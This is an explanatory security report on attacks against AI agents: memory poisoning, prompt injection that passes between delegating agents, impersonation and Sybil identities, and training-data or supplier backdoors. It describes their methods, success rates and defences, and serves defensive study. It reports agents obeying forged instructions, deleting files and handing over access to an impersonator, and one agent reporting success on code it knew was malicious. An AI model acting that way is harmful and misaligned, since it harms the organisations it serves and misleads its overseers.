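The researchers constructed the attacks, so the total does not show how common such attacks are, as the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* also notes. The success rates in *Bad Memory* and *MemMorph* do not show this either, because they measure what happens after someone has planted an entry. Estimating the real frequency would also require knowing how many attackers try, how often their text reaches an agent's memory, and how often a suitable task follows.

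Some real attempts are commercial. Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that open an AI assistant with a ready-made prompt meant to influence what the assistant remembers and which sources it recommends. The effect varied between products and changed over time. The malicious skills on ClawHub are closer to what an intelligence service might do, but no memory poisoning appears to have been publicly linked to a state by early December 2026.

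### Why delay helps a spy and hinders an investigator

An intruder who installs malware usually has to keep it running and communicate with it, and either activity can expose the operation. A false memory needs no upkeep. It can sit unused until the agent handles the relevant negotiation or contract, and the agent then acts on it with its normal permissions. This suits an intelligence service that can wait and already knows which subjects will come up. However, the entry may expire, disappear in a summary or be displaced by newer ones, and the attacker may never find out. A service could reduce that risk by planting entries in the agents of many organisations.

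Investigators start with the session in which the damage occurred, but the agent may have read the malicious web page in another session months earlier. If the organisation keeps memories for a year but logs for only 90 days, it may delete the evidence of where an entry came from long before it deletes the entry. Investigators might also blame the model and replace it, which would leave the false entry in memory for the new model.

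Memory poisoning may leave traces in the order of an agent's tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up where to send information by calling a memory tool. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to call this tool before sending an e-mail, so investigators can search for that sequence. The method would not help with a system like Bedrock, which loads memories without a tool call.

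Another approach is to rerun the task without a suspect memory and see whether the agent behaves differently. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to measure each retrieved entry's influence, notes that testing every entry like this requires a separate replay for each one. Removing one entry at a time could also miss an attack like MemMorph, because two other false records would still support the same conclusion.

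### Defences for stored memory

Recording where each entry came from would help most after an attack. In *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (Help Net Security, 2026), Chris Latimer, head of the agent-memory company Vectorize, says investigators need to know whether a memory came from an MCP server, a tool's response or an insider. With that record, an organisation can find everything else from the same source. However, the source label has to be kept when material is summarised. Bedrock's summary mixed the user's wishes with text from a web page, so the safe course is to mark a whole summary as untrusted if any of its material came from outside. A label also gives false reassurance if the attacker controls a trusted supplier's account.

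Barring outside content from memory would have stopped the Bedrock attack at the first stage, but it would make many agents much less useful. The shipyard's agent, for example, would lose its note that a supplier was late twice, because that note comes from the supplier's own e-mails. A compromise is to store only fixed fields, such as the supplier's name and the number of days late, which leave no room for an instruction, though the numbers could still be false. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that untrusted files should be allowed to supply facts but not to override safety rules. This would help against the key rule but not against MemMorph, which works entirely through false facts.

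Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that filters that inspect entries before storage admit records that look harmless alone but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular trigger appears. In the MemMorph tests, the best of three defences was a second model that checked the agent's memory for suspicious entries, which reduced the attack's success rate from 78.6 to 54.9 per cent.

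Making memory entries expire limits how long an attacker can wait to exploit a false one. A 30-day limit would stop a false entry from affecting a negotiation six months later, unless the agent renewed it. Bedrock's standard summarising prompt includes earlier summaries, so a false entry could pass into a new summary with a later date. The time limit should therefore run from the original source. Expiry suits notes on finished tasks better than lasting rules, which need review instead.

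Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicitly reviewing any change to the most influential files. These files are short, and programmers already have tools for tracking changes to them. A reviewer would probably notice code that reads a private key, but might well approve a request for a particular package version. Nobody can read every entry in a store of thousands, so reviewers should focus on entries that could affect payments, access or destructive actions. Before taking those actions, the agent should also check a current record or ask a person, whatever its memory contains.

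Testing sequences of sessions can reveal attacks that a single test would miss. *MemoryDojo* (2026) provides 93 sequences that each stay within one area of work, such as banking or travel, and 31 that mix four areas and run for up to 60 sessions. It can also place long harmless conversations before the attack to test whether a false entry survives in a crowded memory. An organisation could run similar tests on a copy of its own agent and change the model partway through, which *Bad Memory* did not test. Such tests still depend on the testers thinking of the later task that an attack targets, and an attacker who knows the organisation's plans may choose one they did not consider.

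## Experiments on attacks that pass from one agent to another

A poisoned memory carries an attacker's text from one session into a later one, and delegation can also pass such text between agents within a single task. In delegation, a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, splits the task, gives the parts to sub-agents and acts on their reports. The shipyard's purchasing agent delegated work in this way when it asked a second agent to read the contract.

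Delegation lets each sub-agent specialise and lets the orchestrator assign routine reading to a cheaper model. But the orchestrator then works from a sub-agent's report and may never receive the original document. Some sub-agents also belong to other organisations. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange messages, much as MCP connects an agent to its tools.

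### How a request gains authority

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement scenario in their guidance. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments.

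The agencies do not specify the tool. If it tracked deliveries, the chain might run like this:

| What happens | Whose permissions apply | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery tracker returns a report with a false note about new payment terms | The tracker's, which cover delivery reports only | A normal reply from an approved tool |
| The procurement agent changes the contract to match | The procurement agent's, which cover contracts | A contract change by the agent responsible for contracts |
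| The procurement agent approves an invoice and passes it to a payment agent | The procurement agent's, which cover approvals | An approval by the agent responsible for approvals |
| The payment agent pays | The payment agent's access to the bank | A payment with a valid approval |

Every log entry is accurate, and nobody has impersonated anyone. The log omits only that the new terms came from a tool that wasn't authorised to set them. Each agent checks which agent sent the request but not where it originated, so the request gains authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

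An attack that passes from one agent to another is a confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, with several deputies in a row. An ordinary program can attach the original user's identity to a request and forward both unchanged, but an agent usually writes a new request in its own words, which may mix what its user wanted with what it has read.

### False error reports that made agents run code

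Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a web page or file could exploit this trust. They used AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though only the OpenAI models worked with CrewAI.

The malicious page imitated an error message and offered running a program as a workaround. One sub-agent read the page and reported the problem. The orchestrator treated this as a progress update and had another sub-agent run the program, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers call this laundering because the attacker's request reached the orchestrator as a sub-agent's status report.

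Averaged across models, the web version of the attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. (Simple averages of the paper's figures for individual models are higher, at 49 to 77 per cent.) Three standard prompt injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when the researchers asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o did so in 58 to 90 per cent of the web trials.

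One agent's caution often did not reach the others. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that read files wrote some itself. It added a comment that nobody should execute the code, but a third agent did.

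These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard set of prompt injection tests to an orchestrator with two to four sub-agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of tasks with GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The attacks differed from those of Triedman and colleagues, so the figures do not measure progress against the false error reports. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, which may explain part of its low rate. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

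The same researchers showed that protecting each agent separately can leave the handovers between them open to attack. They protected three agents with CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. A user asked the agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treats everything the orchestrator sends as instructions from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to Slack and also emailed it to the attacker's address.

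### Forged records and cheaper readers

The most informative test on recent products used forged documents rather than planted instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a folder of fictional records and asked 180 questions about them. They left the genuine record in place alongside the forgeries. Most of the forgeries had two warning signs: they were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked the reference line found in every genuine record.

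In one condition, a strong model searched the folder itself. In the other, it had to delegate the search to a cheaper model from the same company and work from that model's report. The strong and cheaper models were Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The table shows how often the system gave the forger's answer.

| Forgery | Claude Code: strong model reads | Claude Code: cheaper model reads | Codex: strong model reads | Codex: cheaper model reads |
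|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note signed by a senior archivist | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Five forged documents of several kinds | 0.6% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 67.8% |
| Correction notice | 17.2% | 71.1% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Correction notice without the warning signs | 97.2% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |

The errors came from having a less careful model read the evidence for the model making the decision. When the strong model delegated the archivist's note to a copy of itself, the error rate stayed at or near zero, and delegation over a folder without forgeries caused no errors. With the five-document forgery in Claude Code, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line every time it read the folder itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus also contributed to the errors, because it still accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases.

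Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Their table supports this only for forgeries that the stronger model can detect. Codex accepted most correction notices even without delegation, and a forgery with no visible flaws deceived both systems almost every time.

The experiment was also limited because the researchers forced the delegation, the questions had only two possible answers, and nobody's money or data was at stake. Repeated runs of the same question gave different answers 13 per cent of the time. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check the claim with one search. However, an explicit instruction to automated readers failed wherever the researchers tried it, so a system can pass a prompt injection test and still accept a forged record.

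In a separate simulation, an attacker misled one agent, which then reported to a second agent that never saw the source. Five capable, recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were tested as the second agent and repeated the first agent's error in 751 of 757 cases. Newer models have appeared since.

### A partner that keeps talking

An outside agent can ask questions, wait for the answers and adjust its approach. In October 2025 Unit 42 demonstrated this with a financial assistant that delegated market research to a malicious agent over A2A. The user asked for a news summary. Before delivering it, the research agent asked plausible follow-up questions, and the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, tools and earlier conversation with the user. In a second demonstration, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for.

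The user received the expected summary both times. An ordinary chat window would probably not have shown the exchange between the agents. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling and attributes it to the trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. It reported no success rate and had not seen the technique used in real attacks.

### A trusted account in Google's repository

Researchers found a similar weakness in a working system, Google's public repository for the Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. Pillar Security reported it to Google in June 2026. The repository used two groups of agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that one group sorted proposals from anyone on the internet, while the other had greater powers and responded only to comments from trusted accounts.

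Google had given the public-facing agent a trusted account. An outsider could therefore plant text in a proposal that led this agent to post a comment, which would start the more powerful agent. The access check worked as designed, because the comment came from a trusted account. Lisichkin demonstrated the attack on a copy of the set-up, not on Google's repository.

The first chain would have let an attacker edit other people's comments and make a malicious change look approved. Google strengthened the repository but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the change. Lisichkin then found that a newly added agent could expose longer-lasting credentials, including one for Google's cloud service. It is not public what those credentials allowed, so the possible damage is uncertain. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because Google had built the connection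 for its own use, but there is no sign that anyone exploited it.

### False names and many names

An attacker can also pose as an agent or person that others already trust. The February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos* (not the later review of the same title by Truong-Le and colleagues) tested this on Discord. A researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the account number and noticed the impersonation. When the researcher tried again in a new private channel, the agent had no record of the first attempt and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access.

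*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that do not check an agent's identity and recognise it only by its place in the workflow. If a call fails and the orchestrator repeats it, any program that answers from the right place passes as the original agent. ASD's ACSC also warns of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes an agent under a legitimate name or a similar one. In A2A, an agent describes itself to other agents in an "agent card". According to *One Agent to Rule Them All*, developers may copy the card's text into the delegating agent's instructions, so a malicious card could also work as a prompt injection.

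A false label can influence an orchestrator even when the label contains no instruction. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful goal. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. When they swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response nearly three times as often.

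When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful advice in 72 per cent of cases on average. This figure comes from a small part of the data, as the researchers counted only 760 such failures in 27,826 valid runs. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many identities. This works wherever a system counts agents, such as in votes or reputation scores, and an operator can copy an agent almost for free. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. The ratio shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them, though owning many agents is not itself an attack. No current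 standard guarantees that agents are distinct entities, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

This weakens the recommendation from ASD's ACSC that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Three approvals add little if one attacker runs all three agents, or if all three rely on the same misled agent's report. The organisation should choose the approving agents and give each of them the original evidence.

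### What a state gains from a supplier's agent

A defence ministry may keep strangers' e-mails away from its agents but let a contractor's agent send them delivery dates and invoices. The contractor probably has fewer security staff than the ministry. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes attacks that use a weakly protected agent, or one registered for the purpose, to reach a better protected one.

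Intelligence services already break into suppliers to reach their customers. Agents add a new risk because an intruder may be able to use the contractor's agent to ask questions and trigger actions inside the ministry without ever logging in there. A state might also not need to break in at all. A company like the one North Korean operators registered for the graphalgo campaign could run an agent with a valid identity and fulfil small orders honestly for a year before misusing the connection.

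A chain of agents also helps a state deny involvement. The ministry's log shows a request from its contractor, and the contractor's log shows its own agent acting on a tool's reply. Investigators would need records from every organisation in the chain, perhaps in several countries, and might conclude that an agent had made a mistake. The agencies warn that such misbehaviour is hard to attribute. But investigators can also try to follow stolen money or data to its destination. The attacker also loses some control, because any agent in the chain may drop or reword the false text.

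As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly attributed an attack that passes from one agent to another to a state. There is also little research on these attacks. Only four of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed came from the search category for attacks between agents.

### What an identity check can prove

ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, which the agent proves with a private key whenever it contacts another agent. The recipient looks the agent up in a trusted registry and refuses any agent or key that is not listed. These checks would stop the false owner on Discord, the program that answers a repeated call and an agent with a deceptively similar name. Separate keys also let an organisation block one agent without stopping the rest.

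The check fails if an attacker steals a key or compromises the authority that issues identities, which a capable intelligence service might attempt. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an operator could also run hundreds of copies of an agent with the same credential, and that tying a credential to one running copy requires hardware support.

Verifying an agent's identity does not protect against a genuine agent that has been misled. In the procurement scenario, the procurement agent would sign the false approval with its own valid key. Like Alibaba Cloud's certificate, the signature would prove where the approval came from but not that it was correct. The trusted account in Google's repository had the same weakness. A signed log would still help investigators by showing which agent to examine first.

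### Limiting what each handover passes on

A misled agent can do less harm if each agent passes on fewer permissions than it has. Suppose the procurement agent may approve payments up to €100,000 to any supplier. It could give the payment agent permission only to pay one supplier's €8,000 invoice within the next ten minutes. The payment agent could not then pay anyone else, even if something it read misled it.

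This works only if the limits come from a reliable source. If the misled procurement agent fills in the amount and the bank account, the narrow permission will authorise the fraudulent payment. The software should therefore take these details from the purchase order that a person approved and refuse any change that arrives through the chain of agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats overspending a budget or acting after a deadline as a separate threat from impersonation, and ordinary software can enforce both budgets and deadlines.

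The agencies recommend a time limit on each delegation and a record of who granted it. The time limit prevents an attacker from using an old permission months later. In the scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's access only once, so a time limit would have forced another review. A time limit would not stop the chain in the table, which could finish in minutes.

Checks on every call address the same mistake. ASD's ACSC recommends that a central service decide on each request as it arrives and that agents prove their identity again before each privileged action. But if the service checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, it will allow every payment the agent approves. It also needs to compare the payment with the original order and the bank account on file. Such checks add delay and someone has to write the rules, so an organisation might start with payments,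 deletions and messages that leave its network.

Peters-Gill and colleagues address the loss of information about where text came from. Their system sends instructions and data to the next agent separately, and the surrounding software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded. A false account number could still be passed along as data, so any payment would need its own check.

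Unit 42 recommends that a person confirm high-impact actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. That person should see the original document as well as the agents' summary. The agent that makes the final decision should also see the original. In Wang and Mannby's simulation, giving the final model the source record reduced its errors to zero in 780 trials, although the agent reporting to it was still misled. In a smaller test with real agent software, requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. Warning that the records might be unreliable cut them to 1 in 40, but the difference between the two results is too small to show which measure is better.

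## Poisoned, compromised or stolen models

The attacks described so far work on a sound model, through the text it reads or the software around it. An attacker can also target the model itself by influencing its training data, supplying one that already contains hidden behaviour, or stealing a copy of its weights. An organisation could then still have a compromised agent after clearing the agent's memory and checking every software package.

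### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text, most of it collected from the public web. They then teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools, which is called post-training. Anyone who publishes on the web can try to get text into the pretraining data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because tests that lack the trigger won't reveal it.

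Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They repeated each combination three times and trained 72 models in all.

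Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

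With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

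The team also poisoned a later training stage, teaching an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The study does not show whether its findings hold for leading commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more poisoned documents.

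### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both of those last questions a year later in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could replace that program at any time.

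The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally in a request from that company's staff. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Trigger: ordinary file path | Trigger: planted rare string |
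|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but Hu and colleagues argue that an agent in regular use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5 against 58.3 per cent for the largest model), so their scores did not reveal the backdoor.

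The most effective documents were ordinary prose, such as change notes and manuals, that stated the false rule as a fact. With the file-path trigger, they produced the 92.7 per cent in the table, while imitation conversations showing the agent obeying the rule reached only 3.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches a model new ways to respond but does not correct its false beliefs. A filter for suspicious conversations in the training data would miss the more dangerous documents.

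These results do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent, because the 0.1 per cent in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500, the planted string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for the full number in the same training run. They did not test the file-path trigger with fewer documents. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with size, but the largest model they tested was tiny by commercial standards.

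A state could easily produce half a million documents, because a language model can write them, as one did for this experiment. Getting them into a developer's data and past its filters is harder, as is waiting for the developer to train and release a model. A criminal would have little idea when or whether the attack would work. An intelligence service could choose a trigger that occurs only inside one ministry or contractor, so that a model used around the world would misbehave for a single victim. This is an inference from the file-path result, and there is no public sign that anyone has tried it.

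### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known state-aligned effort to fill the web with text that models might absorb. It consists of well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, later estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites seemed to have few human readers, the group suggested that they might be aimed at language models.

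In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were leading questions or were written as if by a propagandist. Later that year, a study by Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available information explained the results better than successful manipulation of the models did.

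Neither test isolates the effect of training on Pravda articles. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and one that links to a Pravda article probably found it that way. That is closer to the planted web pages discussed earlier than to a change in the model's weights. To show an effect from training, researchers would need to switch off web search and compare models trained with and without the articles.

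Attackers do seem able to get text into training data. Hu and colleagues cite work by Graf and colleagues showing that propaganda can get through realistic systems for collecting web text. The Pravda network publishes far more documents than the agent experiment needed, but it spreads claims meant for every reader, and nobody appears to have found backdoor triggers in its articles. The network is evidence that a state-aligned group can publish on this scale, but its effect on models is disputed.

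### Chinese models and agent hijacking

Many developers start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, instead of pretraining their own, and so inherit whatever its maker put into it. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models. Much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The report is a political document that compares these models to Huawei's network equipment and calls for an American alternative, but renamed models are hard to trace regardless of the report's politics.

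The main evidence on how such models behave as agents comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away login details.

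In individual tasks, attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing e-mails in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, but GPT-5's weights are not public, so part of the gap could come from protections that OpenAI adds around its model.

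CAISI was also assessing its own country's competitors. Its tasks include evaluating "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason for independent replication, but CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though it put the model's abilities about eight months behind the American frontier.

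The hijacking figures are now more than a year old, and CAISI's published summaries of later Chinese models contain no new ones. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers ability and cost, and its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability and censorship. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when its user told it to, but this does not show how easily an outsider could hijack it. A ministry considering a current Chinese model therefore needs its own hijacking tests.

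The fact that a model is easy to hijack is also poor evidence of a Chinese plan, because any attacker can exploit the weakness, including one working against China. Less training in resisting planted instructions would explain the results just as well.

### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 that looks more like a backdoor. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only an irrelevant description of the customer. Without a description, 19 per cent of the programs had security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent had severe flaws. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

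The company's figure of almost 50 per cent is an increase relative to the starting rate. Each description produced 250 programs (50 tasks, five attempts each), so the Tibet figure means 68 flawed programs where about 48 would have been normal. The researchers tried 121 descriptions, so some large differences will arise by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the Chinese authorities consider several of the affected words sensitive. Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it was right in 91 per cent of the cases that a person checked.

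CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which may then have affected unrelated work. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

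The flaws fit this explanation better than sabotage. One flawed program was not valid code, and another left its administration page open to anyone. A saboteur would want a working program with a single hidden weakness they know how to exploit. CrowdStrike found a general decline in quality, whereas evidence of intent would be a precise trigger that repeatedly produced the same exploitable flaw while similar words had no effect.

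The customer is less safe whatever the cause. An intelligence service that knew of the effect could expect a Tibetan organisation using the model to produce somewhat weaker software, even if the service had planted nothing in the model.

### When the supplier plants the backdoor

A supplier who wants a backdoor can train it directly into the model, without having to get documents into anyone's training data. The customer then usually trains the model further. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this further training removes the backdoor. They give an example of such training in Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but they do not suggest that Kimi contains a backdoor.

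The researchers planted a backdoor in three open models by training them to send a file of passwords to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code they were reading. The researchers then played an innocent customer, training each model on examples of successful programming work and afterwards rewarding it for solving programming tasks. In a second version, the attacker prepared the backdoor before release to better withstand this kind of training. The attacker knew what the customer would use the model for but did not have the customer's data.

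| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: attacks that still worked | Prepared backdoor: attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 8% | 36% |

Before the customer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. Training on examples removed most of it, but rewarding the model for solved tasks hardly changed what was left, so a customer cannot rely on its own training to clean a model it got from someone else. None of the models sent the file in 100 tests without the trigger.

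The ordinary backdoor also damaged the 30-billion-parameter model, reducing the share of tasks it solved in a standard programming test from 33.7 per cent to 6.7 per cent. A customer who compared this score with the published one would have noticed that something was wrong. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks even without a backdoor, so their scores could not fall. Zhan and colleagues thus showed that a backdoor can last, but not that an attacker can hide one in a capable coding model without damaging it.

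A reviewer can look for a backdoor in ordinary software, such as the malicious packages in the PromptMink campaign, by reading the code, but can't read the billions of numbers that make up a model in the same way. A state could also pressure a model's maker, under laws such as those described for Alibaba Cloud, or place an employee in its training team. Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a government has put a backdoor in a released model.

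### What a thief gains from model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy without paying for the training, and can run it without the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial version, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. A thief who wants to attack agents can also practise on the copy. Theft does not change the model that customers use. To change that, an intruder would have to sabotage the developer's own copy.

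An attacker can already test attacks on a commercial model by opening an account. But the provider can look for accounts that send thousands of suspicious prompts, close them, and train the next version to resist what they tried. The provider can't see the prompts an attacker sends to a stolen copy. The attacker can also examine the copy's internal values, and could use a probe like that of Ye and colleagues to select the best wording before sending anything to the victim.

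Attacks developed on a stolen model may also work on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which succeeded against the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An attacker with a private copy of a highly resistant model could therefore develop attacks for many agents. This is an inference, because the competition did not involve stolen weights.

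The copy does not include the victim's standing instructions, tools or filters, which is the kind of information requested in Alibaba Cloud's error message. It also becomes outdated as the provider releases new models, and a large model needs expensive hardware to run. Attackers don't need to steal open-weight models because they can download the same file as the victim. An organisation that runs such a model on its own network keeps its traffic away from outsiders, but any attacker can practise privately on the same model.

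Developers can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training their own model on its answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The copy has different weights from the original. If it is easier to hijack, CAISI's finding suggests that attacks developed on it would often fail against the original, so an intelligence service that wants to rehearse attacks would still have a reason to steal the real model.

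### The December 2026 security ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Anyone can apply RAND's public scale, so a rating does not mean that RAND inspected either company's systems. An outsider without access to those systems could not confirm how well the protections work.

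Some on-the-record evidence supports the two unnamed sources. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading AI developer had reached the required level. This admission is better evidence than the unnamed sources because it goes against Anthropic's interest, although it does not specify a security level.

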